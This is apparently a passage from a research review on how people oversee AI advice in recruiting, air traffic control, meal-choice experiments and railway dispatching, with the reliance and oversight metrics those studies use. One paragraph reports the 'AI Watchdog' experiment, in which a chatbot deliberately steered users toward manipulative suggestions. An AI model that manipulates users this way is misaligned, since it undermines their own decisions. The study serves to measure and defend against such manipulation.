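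A ranking is harder to check than a single score because it compares people. Fok and Weld give the example of finding which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. They expect that showing the route to the recommended exit would not help much, but showing the shortest route to each exit would. For a recruiter, this would mean seeing the evidence for the first and second applicants side by side. Even then, the recruiter could not tell from the CVs who will do the job better, because that also depends on things nobody knows yet.

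People also have to open the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who received AI answers with source links clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Two short evidence documents for each claim were a click away in the same window, and 64% of the participants opened both for every claim.

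Written explanations reduced this checking. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Reliance on wrong verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups (32% to 39%). Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much that access protected them from relying on wrong verdicts. It suggests that recruiters are more likely to look at the CV if the relevant section opens inside the dashboard, and less likely if a fluent summary is already there.

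Language models can easily produce such summaries. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that these models can give reasons for a ranking and recommends checking those reasons against the source evidence instead of judging them by how plausible they sound. It also suggests ranking applicants only when the evidence clearly separates them. Otherwise the software could show a tie, prompt for a missing fact or leave the decision to the recruiter. A tie would at least give the recruiter a reason to open both CVs.

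## Air traffic controllers assessing AI agents that direct aircraft

Each air traffic controller directs the aircraft in a block of airspace called a sector. The controller issues clearances, which tell pilots to fly a certain heading, change speed, or climb or descend to a certain level. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. Each aircraft must also leave the sector at the level agreed with the next controller.

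Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, note that current tools predict flight paths and possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do about them. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, report that control rooms and cockpits so far use AI in operation only for tasks that are not critical to safety, such as weather prediction. The evidence on how controllers would check AI advice therefore comes from simulators.

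Much of the recent work comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (which provides air traffic control in the UK), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project develops agents (programs that choose clearances themselves) and explores how they could propose these to controllers. Its agent Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts. Another agent, Falcon, searches for the most efficient flight paths that meet the safety and exit requirements.

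### Agents that kept aircraft apart but failed on safety

Carvell and colleagues tested both agents with exercises from the five-month basic course for NATS trainees, which follows requirements set by the UK regulator. Each agent directed aircraft in three half-hour exercises that the project had held back for testing. Instructors watched and wrote reports, which a certified assessor used to decide whether each agent was good enough in four competencies.

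| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk. In the first round, for example, the assessor noted that three aircraft had missed their exit levels. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in the second round every aircraft reached its level.

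The assessor commented that no aircraft came too close to another under either agent. But the safety grades also depend on whether the agent ensured separation, as trainees must, by giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose one aircraft is climbing through the level of another, and the software predicts that they will pass 7 miles apart. A change in the wind or a slow response from a pilot could reduce that to 4 miles. A trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, plus one unsafe clearance.

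Judging an agent's method is also more informative than counting losses of separation in such a short test. If these losses happen at random, an agent that causes none in 90 minutes could still cause up to about two an hour (the upper 95% confidence limit). An overseer who approves every clearance that seems to keep aircraft apart would miss the weakness that the instructors found.

Professional judgment is an imperfect standard. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, and their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59, which is well above chance but far from full agreement. They agreed about as well on the agents' runs as on human trainees' runs, which suggests that the agents' unfamiliar behaviour did not make grading harder.

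### Seeing which aircraft an agent took into account

The instructors judged what the agents did, and Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, studied whether controllers could also work out why. They asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen circled the others that limited where it could safely and efficiently go. A scrolling list showed recent clearances. For Falcon, the screen also showed the planned paths. Hawk plans only its next clearance, so controllers had to infer any longer plan from the list.

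In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one called "basically nothing". At that rate, a 10-mile gap takes 25 minutes to shrink to 5 miles. The controllers could tell from the marking that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups. A list of clearances alone might have shown them an unnecessary instruction but not the misjudgment behind it.

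The display was less useful when Hawk failed to act. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers thought could have resumed its own navigation. They recognised this as "over controlling" but could not explain why Hawk did it. Circles around other aircraft show which traffic an agent is taking into account, but they do not show which rule is keeping an old instruction in force.

Falcon's display showed more of the information a controller would want, but one participant described it as "a lot to interpret". Falcon optimises the paths of several aircraft together. If aircraft A has to avoid B, and B has to avoid C, then C also counts as relevant to A's plan, so a controller judging A's path has to look at all three. The plans may also have been harder to read because they did not follow familiar patterns. Carvell and colleagues found that Falcon tended to use highly optimised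 paths rather than the orderly, repeatable techniques that trainees learn.

Procter and colleagues report that controllers could lose trust in a transparent and safe agent if its work fell below their standards. One participant described growing negativity after an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Such distrust may be justified, since the instructors also found serious faults in runs where nothing went wrong. But a controller could also distrust a good solution because it looks unusual, and so reject correct advice. Telling justified from mistaken distrust would require cases with a known right answer, which the study did not include.

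The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The participants watched the agent without directing any traffic themselves. Asking people to comment on an agent also keeps their attention on it, so these sessions probably show how well controllers can diagnose errors under good conditions. A controller supervising the same agent through a quiet night shift may notice much less.

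One way to deal with limited time is to separate the live display from the full explanation. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) propose this for Mallard, a third Bluebird agent, in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. During live work, controllers would see the planned paths, the points where clearances will be due, and any conflicts, each with a suggested solution. Afterwards, they could replay the history of each conflict on a timeline showing its type, the strategy Mallard chose from a ranked list, and the resulting change of plan. In one example, a controller can move the timeline about 13 minutes ahead and watch one aircraft descend through the path of another.

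Mallard's design also addresses the fault the instructors found in Hawk and Falcon. Before accepting a plan, the agent simulates what would happen if radio contact failed and the aircraft received no further instructions for 15 minutes. If it finds no safe plan, it sends the conflicting aircraft to free levels and alerts a controller. This is a sensible emergency measure, but it leaves a controller to handle the hardest cases at short notice, the difficulty Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested how well they work for controllers.

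### Showing the safe options instead of one answer

Software can also help a controller without choosing a solution. A solution-space display shows which actions are safe and leaves the choice to the person. The idea comes from ecological interface design, an approach that makes the limits on an action visible so that people can see for themselves what is possible. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, compare three versions:

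- The Solution Space Diagram surrounds an aircraft with the headings and speeds it could fly and colours the unsafe ones.
- The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the stretches of a planned route where a conflict would occur.
- The Travel Space Representation shows where a controller could place an extra waypoint to steer around a conflict without too much delay.

The geometry of the first version is fairly simple. Subtract the other aircraft's velocity from your own to get your movement relative to it. If both fly straight at constant speed, you will come within 5 miles of it when your relative movement points at it to within an angle *θ* on either side, where

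sin *θ* = 5 / *d*

and *d* is the distance between the two aircraft in nautical miles. At 40 miles, *θ* is about 7 degrees, and at 10 miles it is 30 degrees. On the diagram, each nearby aircraft therefore blocks a roughly triangular area of headings and speeds, which widens as the two get closer.

If software recommends a heading inside a blocked area of the diagram, the controller can see the mistake without working out how the software reached its answer. A list of important features, like those in the recruiting dashboards, does not allow this check. The diagram also shows alternatives that a controller who dislikes the recommendation can consider.

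The check covers only what the diagram represents, so a heading in the clear area may still be a poor choice, for example because it sends the aircraft away from its exit. If the diagram and the recommendation use the same faulty position data, such as the duplicated aircraft that caused many of the West African false alerts, the recommendation will match the diagram even though both are wrong.

Maastricht's upper-airspace control centre introduced a display based on this concept in 2024. It is one of the few designs in this field that controllers use with real traffic. According to Zou and colleagues, studies have found that such displays support controllers effectively but don't necessarily make traffic more efficient. People often choose solutions that are safe but not the best.

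Zou and colleagues therefore use the same safe and unsafe regions in an algorithm that finds efficient routes with several turns. In a Dutch sector, its fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds per route on average, fast enough that a controller could try one change after another and see the consequences immediately. A person can trace every step of the search, but Zou and colleagues point out that this does not mean controllers understand it, and they did not test whether controllers do.

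### Advice that resembles the controller's own solution

Two controllers may solve the same conflict differently, one by turning the first aircraft behind the second and the other by turning the second behind the first. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a system's solutions, and the reasoning behind them, match those of the individual user.

In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) tested how controllers respond to software that solves conflicts as they do, by disguising the controllers' own solutions as its advice. They recorded how controllers solved conflicts, then showed them the same conflicts in a form they would not recognise. In the largest trial of the project, called MUFASA, 16 Irish controllers received their own solution half of the time and a colleague's different but workable one the other half, according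 to the magazine Leonardo Times. They accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. Even so, they rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project.

In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined why controllers would reject replays of their own solutions. They had 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees, solve the same conflict four times, mixed in with other conflicts. Only three turned the same aircraft right every time, although ten were consistent by at least one of four broader definitions. Some controllers in the first trial may therefore have rejected a replay because they would have solved the conflict differently that day.

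The follow-up did not confirm that conformance makes a large difference. Trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice based on their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice of both kinds. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, one because there was "no reason to distrust" it. That was reasonable in this experiment, because the researchers had told everyone the advice would always solve the conflict.

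The later MAHALO project used machine learning to generate the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each received advice that matched their own preferences, advice that matched the group's, and "optimised" advice that ignored both. The advice came with a line showing the new heading, the line and a solution-space diagram, or both plus text stating the intended distance between the aircraft. Controllers could accept the advice as it was or change it first.

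Personal advice did not consistently do better than optimised advice. In one conflict, Italian controllers changed the planned distance by an average of 0.54 miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 miles when it was personal. For the same conflict in Sweden, the averages were 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice. The optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for about 7 miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came late and aimed for more than 10. The personal models were also weak, because the researchers had only six solutions from each controller for each conflict, and most controllers' solutions varied.

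Extra information did not significantly increase acceptance overall, and in some cases it seemed to reduce it. In one of the two conflicts, Italian controllers given the fullest explanation typically left the optimised advice's distance unchanged if it was close to the distance they preferred, and changed it by 2.57 miles if it was not. Stating the intended distance apparently helped them see whether they agreed, which is roughly what an explanation should do, but a designer who measured success by acceptance would count this as a failure.

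Neither project tested whether controllers catch wrong advice, and conformance could make that harder. Suppose a controller would choose a poor solution in 200 of 10,000 conflicts. An adviser that makes equally many mistakes, but independently, would also recommend a poor solution in only 4 of those 200. In the other 196, its disagreement would give the controller a reason to look again. An adviser that copied the controller perfectly would repeat all 200 poor solutions, and each would look right to the controller.

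*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early paper from MAHALO, sorts systems by conformance and transparency. It describes high-conformance advice as "doing the right thing" and low-conformance advice as "doing a strange thing". These labels make it easy to confuse familiarity with quality, because a familiar solution may be wrong and a strange one may be better than the controller's own.

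Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge that conformance can reproduce human errors. They suggest that a new system start with familiar advice and make it less familiar as controllers come to trust the system, so that they can eventually learn better solutions from it. This might help adoption, but controllers who have spent months accepting familiar advice may have stopped checking by the time the advice changes. An experiment could test this by planting errors in both familiar and unfamiliar advice and comparing how often controllers catch them.

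### An assistant for ordering landings and take-offs

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain, shows how a system can also make acceptance the default. Stroeve and colleagues use it as the main example for their assessment method. Arriving and departing aircraft share one runway at Alicante. A machine-learning model predicts when each arrival will land, and an optimiser then proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway.

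Suppose the order is a Ryanair landing, a KLM take-off and a British Airways landing. If the British Airways aircraft approaches too fast, the assistant may move it ahead of the KLM departure. The numbers on the controller's list blink, a magenta box marks the change, and a short message gives the reason, such as "BAW412 approaching too fast". The controller can request a more detailed explanation.

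The controller accepts the new order by following it, without having to press an "accept" button. They reject it by selecting the KLM flight and clearing it for take-off, and the assistant then restores the old order. This saves work at a busy moment, but if the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the list.

Stroeve and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. An arriving aircraft is first in line, and the assistant moves a waiting departure ahead of it. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the blinking. The controller later looks at the list, hesitates, and clears the departure in the order shown. The arriving aircraft is now too close, so its crew has to break off the landing to avoid a collision. The danger is greater if the predicted landing time was wrong, for example because the training data did not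 cover the day's wind. The model was trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, not on real operations.

The recommendations include more prominent changes and optional sounds for critical warnings, which would make the change harder to miss. However, the list would still count no response as agreement. A mark that stayed until the controller confirmed or reversed the change would distinguish an order they had checked from one they had never noticed, but it would require an extra action or add clutter to the screen.

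Controllers tried the prototype in eight sessions in a realistic tower simulator. They found its explanations clear and valued it as an extra safety net, but some explanations came late and the advice was sometimes too cautious. Stroeve and colleagues list overreliance as a possible problem and note that a controller who follows bad advice may be liable for the result. They recommend showing how certain each piece of advice is and having controllers regularly work without the assistant to keep their skills. They also recommend repeating the simulations with deliberately wrong sequences to measure how many controllers detect.

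## Interface features compared in experiments

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested six interface features, including a confidence display like the one Stroeve and colleagues recommend for tower controllers. All six were tested on the same task. Participants looked at photographs of two meals and chose the meal that would keep blood sugar more stable in a person with type 2 diabetes.

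The researchers recruited 108 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone with medical expertise in diabetes. Each participant judged 20 pairs of meals in three phases. They first chose a meal on their own. They then saw an AI's recommendation, without a reason, and could change their answer. In the third phase they also saw one of the six features and could change their answer again. The correct answer came from a formula, based on American Diabetes Association guidelines, that compares the protein, fat and carbohydrate in the two meals.

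Eighteen people used each feature. The table's last column shows whether, from the second phase to the third, they got better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong.

| Feature | What participants saw or did | Match between reliance and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | A short reason, such as one meal having fewer carbohydrates | Slightly better, not significant |
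| Visual explanation | Labels on the foods in each photograph | Slightly better, not significant |
| Confidence levels | The AI's confidence as a percentage, and an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right | Significantly better |
| Human feedback | Entered their own confidence and their guess at the AI's | Little change |
| Reflective questions | Three questions about how the foods affect blood sugar | Reported as both better and worse |
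| Performance display | A bar chart of the AI's and the participant's past right and wrong answers | Slightly worse, not significant |

Confidence levels also raised accuracy significantly. With the visual explanations and the performance display, people still tended to follow wrong recommendations. The paper reports in one passage that the reflective questions significantly improved the match and in a later one that they reduced it, so its results don't show whether such questions help. The questions did sometimes reveal what the AI had misread. One participant found the AI unreliable because it "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there was none. The nurse with the loose cuff had no such clue. These clues aren't conclusive, though, because an AI that misreads one food may still recommend the right meal.

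The confidence result has a weakness. The researchers estimated a participant's chance of being right by giving a language model the participant's earlier choices and the correct answer for the current pair of meals. The earlier choices apparently included the participant's answer for the same pair. A low percentage could therefore have been a hint that this answer was wrong. A system used at work could not give such a hint, because nobody would know the correct answer yet.

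No group saw the meals a third time without a new feature, so some of the changes may come from looking again. With groups of 18, the experiment could detect only large effects. If a change was statistically significant with one feature but not with another, that does not show that the first feature works better.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of oversight

Chen and colleagues also report, for all 108 participants, how answers changed after people saw the AI's recommendations. The AI was right in 1,674 of 2,160 decisions (77.5%). The following rates come from the paper's counts.

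| Measure | Participants | A perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Rejected wrong advice (catch rate) | 26.3% | 100% |
| Rejected correct advice (false override rate) | 20.5% | 0% |
| Changed a wrong first answer to match correct advice | 41.6% | 100% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 53.7% | 100% |

The participants could barely tell right recommendations from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.2), although they look almost perfect when judged by agreement alone. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 42% of cases where it was right and 46% where it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5% with the AI's help, but accepting every recommendation would have raised it to 77.5%.

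In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI at the right times. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Agreement also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. Trust ratings have a similar problem, since people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

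The last two rows of the table, which researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, avoid the overlap by counting only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. They therefore leave out cases in which both were wrong at first, which the catch rate includes. These cases matter for oversight because they are dangerous: no disagreement prompts the person to look again. In 283 of the 486 cases where the AI was wrong, the participant's first answer was wrong too, and 264 of those answers stayed wrong.

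Measuring relative reliance also requires asking people for an answer before they see the advice, which 20 of the 22 studies did. This step may itself make people less likely to follow wrong advice, so staff at an organisation that shows the advice first may not do as well as the participants in these studies.

### When a confidence display can work

A confidence display is calibrated if its percentages match how often the system is right. For example, about 60% of the recommendations marked "60%" should be correct.

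Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 880 right. It does well on the 800 easy cases and poorly on the 200 hard ones.

| Cases | Recommendations that are right | Calibrated display | Overconfident display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 760 (95%) | 95% | 99% |
| 200 hard | 120 (60%) | 60% | 90% |

An overseer working alone would get 70% of the hard cases right. With the calibrated display, it makes sense for the overseer to follow the system on the easy cases and decide the hard ones personally. This leaves 40 errors on the easy cases and 60 on the hard ones, a total of 100 compared with the system's 120. With the overconfident display, the overseer sees 90%, assumes the system is also the better judge of the hard cases, and leaves all 120 errors uncorrected.

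Calibrated confidence scores may not show overseers which cases to check. If a system is right 88% of the time, a display that showed "88%" beside every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated but would not help them choose. Overseers also need a realistic idea of their own accuracy, because someone who gets only half of the hard cases right would do better to follow the system on those cases, even when its confidence is only 60%.

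Overseers could learn to discount an overconfident display only if they found out which recommendations were wrong, and recruiters, for example, rarely do. An employer can check the display more easily by comparing its stated percentages with the results of several hundred past cases.

Chen and colleagues asked the AI to state its confidence as a percentage, but they do not report how often it was right at each level. One participant was unsure whether to trust the number. Other evidence for confidence displays is weak. According to Raees and Papangelis, showing people the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance in one study. In an earlier experiment with meals, adding the AI's confidence to an explanation did not improve people's decisions.

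### Making people think before they accept advice

That earlier experiment is better known for introducing cognitive forcing to AI decision support. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions:

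- **Own judgment first:** People record an answer, then see the advice and can change their answer. A disagreement gives them a reason to examine the case again.
- **Delay:** The screen shows a message that the AI is processing the image for 30 seconds before the advice appears. People may form their own view while they wait.
- **Advice on request:** People see the advice only if they click a button, so they can decide without it.

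Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret these steps as changing how much effort people save by accepting advice. Normally, accepting advice saves people from working out the answer, but someone who has already worked it out saves much less by accepting the advice unread.

Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to look at a photograph of a meal, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time; otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

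| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but removed less than half of the harm from wrong advice. The three versions did not differ significantly. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people roughly 5 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. That tradeoff is reasonable if the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If it were wrong only once in 20 cases and these rates stayed the same, forcing would add very roughly five errors for each one it prevented.

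According to the paper's abstract, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is mainly a correlation, as people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Average willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between designs with forcing (3.62 out of 5) and those without it (3.78), but people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64).

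Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

Recording a judgment before seeing any advice does not guarantee that people will stick to it. Everyone in Chen and colleagues' experiment also answered first, but they gave up 46% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

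### Later versions and failures

A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasons so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments with this approach, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the earlier maze experiments, because hiding part of an explanation makes the answer harder to check.

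In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 Prolific participants five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

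People who identified assumptions overlooked significantly fewer errors than people who answered the "what if" questions. But no version of the questions differed significantly from having no questions, so the experiment does not establish that either kind reduces overreliance. In a further analysis that adjusted for individual differences, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions, which makes their apparent advantage even less certain. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although overreliance was highest in the group that answered them.

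In *AI Watchdog* (2026), requiring people to write a reply to each warning, a form of cognitive forcing, seems to have cancelled the warnings' benefit. In the experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Participants without any protection followed 71.7% of its manipulative suggestions, while those warned by a separate program at the time followed 53.7%. Those who also had to reply to each warning did not do significantly better than those without protection. Writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but the researchers did not measure attention. With 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a small benefit. The paper cites another 2026 experiment, by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

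These failures suggest that the content of the extra step matters more than the effort it takes. Asking a recruiter whether the CV lists a degree directs their attention to something that could reveal a mistake. A recruiter who is only asked to reflect on the recommendation may use the extra time to think of reasons to agree.

The AI can also respond to a person's reasoning instead of recommending an answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people use two assistants to put together an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. One assistant gave recommendations. The other had people first write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then inserted comments into their text. The commenting assistant fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while the recommending assistant required less effort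 and gave them more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. The experiment is too small to settle which is better, and it can't provide a catch rate because a portfolio has no single correct answer.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

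An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, found the same overall pattern in a much larger set of studies. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The update has 1,955 results for the first comparison but only 171 for the second, because most studies did not measure the AI alone. The 95% confidence interval for the second comparison runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the 2024 figure, so the change does not establish that combinations have got worse. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

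Participants in Chen and colleagues' study followed the same pattern. They were more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. A company that compared only people with and without the AI would count this as a success. These results do not show that the company should remove the overseer, because they are averages from the researchers' tasks, in which people often have no more information than the AI. Averages are also a poor measure of rare errors that cause serious harm, and those errors may be the main reason for having an overseer. But given these results, an organisation cannot assume that its final decisions will be more accurate because a person makes them.

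### Online participants and professionals

Most of the evidence on these features comes from people who do not make such decisions for a living. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on meal planning for diabetes, no patient ate the meals and participants could gain only a $1 bonus for accuracy, although Chen and colleagues call the task a high-stakes decision.

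Professionals might benefit more from judging first than participants in the meal experiment did, because their own first answers would often be better. When the AI was wrong in that experiment, only 42% of participants' first answers were right, so many had no correct answer to keep. But a nurse who sees forty scores in a shift would spend 20 minutes waiting if each had a 30-second delay, and nurses who had to answer first might start entering quick answers just to get to the advice.

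Single-session experiments cannot show whether this would happen. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have tested forcing and reflection mainly in single sessions. In doctoral thesis experiments with lay users, Zhang found that people were especially likely to overrely on AI when decisions were hard and after repeated use.

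A forcing step would take less time if the interface asked for the overseer's own judgment only in the 200 hard cases from the confidence example. The 40 errors among the easy cases would remain, and the system would have to be able to tell which cases were hard.

Experiments on these interfaces usually rely on lay participants, but an aviation study that Reicherts and colleagues describe tested pilots. One version of the software continuously supported pilots by gathering relevant information and highlighting constraints at nearby airports, without recommending an airport. Pilots accepted this support better than recommendations and overrelied on it less. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations.

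## Railway dispatchers directing small AI functions instead of approving plans

When a tree falls on a railway line, a dispatcher decides which trains wait, which take another route and which turn back early. DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's railway network, is introducing software that recommends such measures. Zieger and Richta (2025), who work for the company, say it should help most in stressful situations with many conflicts between trains. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025), recommendations arrive at one-minute intervals. The dispatcher accepts or rejects them and phones the decision to the signaller, who operates the switches and signals. Hard-wired safety systems block unsafe movements, so if the dispatcher accepts a bad recommendation, it mainly causes delays.

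Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* that people are normally unable to supervise an autonomous AI. Dispatchers stay responsible for decisions they can no longer reconstruct, and they risk losing skill and attention, as Bainbridge described. Explanations do not change this role, because dispatchers still only accept or reject finished answers.

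An alternative developed in the EU-funded project AI4REALNET is to give the AI smaller jobs. Each job is done by a "primitive", an AI function narrow enough for people to easily understand its purpose and how it works, much like the sorting and comparing operations in a computer program. The dispatcher sets the strategy and priorities and chooses which functions to use, and the functions do the detailed work. A function's internal mechanism can remain opaque, as long as the dispatcher can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output.

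### Finding functions of the right size

The method starts with researchers observing or interviewing dispatchers to learn what they do and why. The researchers then draw up a hierarchical task analysis, which divides an overall goal into subgoals, tasks and subtasks. Beginning with the smallest subtasks, they rate each one low, medium or high on three criteria. If a subtask doesn't rate high on all three, they rate the larger task it belongs to, and continue upwards until they find one that does.

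| Criterion | Questions about each task |
|---|---|
| Clarity of purpose | Does it directly serve the higher goal? Is it clear which trains or tracks it concerns? Does its name reveal its purpose? |
| Process transparency | Does it perform one recognisable type of action, such as checking or comparing? Can someone state what information it needs? |
| Granularity | Does it have a clear start, end and result? Does it combine with other functions without hidden side effects? Can a person manage the combination? |

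"Select the best rerouting strategy" does not work as a small AI function because it combines several actions and trade-offs. "Best" could mean the least total delay or the fewest missed connections, and a dispatcher who sees only the result cannot tell which. Identifying the trains affected by a disruption at a given place and time works much better. The function needs the blocked section, the time period and the trains' planned routes, and it returns every train whose route crosses that section during that period.

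Moving up a level helps when a task is too small. Reading one train's scheduled time is of little use by itself, but the task above it may be listing the affected trains, which is useful. A task that is already too broad, such as "select the best rerouting strategy", only gets broader at a higher level, so the researchers would have to divide it further or leave the choice to the dispatcher. The ratings also depend on judgment, so two researchers could end up with different functions for the same job.

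### One disruption from start to finish

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a section of line at 16:10, and the repair crew expects to clear it by 17:40. A set of small functions might handle the blockage as follows, although Dettling and colleagues do not work through a whole disruption themselves.

1. The dispatcher marks the section and the period. A function lists the nine trains due to cross it.
2. Another function lists the open routes each train could use and the delay on each.
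3. The dispatcher decides that commuter trains should keep running every half hour and that freight can wait. A function sorts the trains accordingly.
4. The dispatcher assigns routes. A function marks any two trains that would need the same track at the same time, and the dispatcher holds one of them back.
5. A function drafts the messages to the signallers, which the dispatcher checks and sends.
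6. A function reports any train that runs more than three minutes off the new plan. If the repair takes longer, the dispatcher changes the end time and starts again from the first list.

Suppose that a tenth train was due to cross at 16:05 but is running ten minutes late. If the first function uses timetable times, it leaves this train out. A dispatcher who knows the rule can see why the train is missing and add it. The same omission would be harder to notice and explain in a finished plan for nine trains.

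A dispatcher who understands the rule can still be misled by bad data. If nobody has recorded a closure on the diversion, the second function will offer a closed route, and the dispatcher will have no more warning than the nurse with the loose cuff did.

### What the division could cost

Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested any of these functions. Dividing the work among them might not always help, partly because separate functions may find worse solutions than a single optimiser. Suppose trains A and B both need a diversion, and the northern route has room for only one. Going north delays either train by 10 minutes. Going south delays A by 14 minutes and B by 25. A function that gives each train in turn its quickest available route sends A north and B south, for a total delay of 35 minutes. Sending A south and B north would reduce the total to 24 minutes.

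A dispatcher could spot that swap, but ten trains with two possible routes each can be routed in 1,024 ways. Unite!'s *Hybrid Intelligence for Smarter Railways* (2026), an article about a joint university project, adds that each dispatching decision can cause further conflicts.

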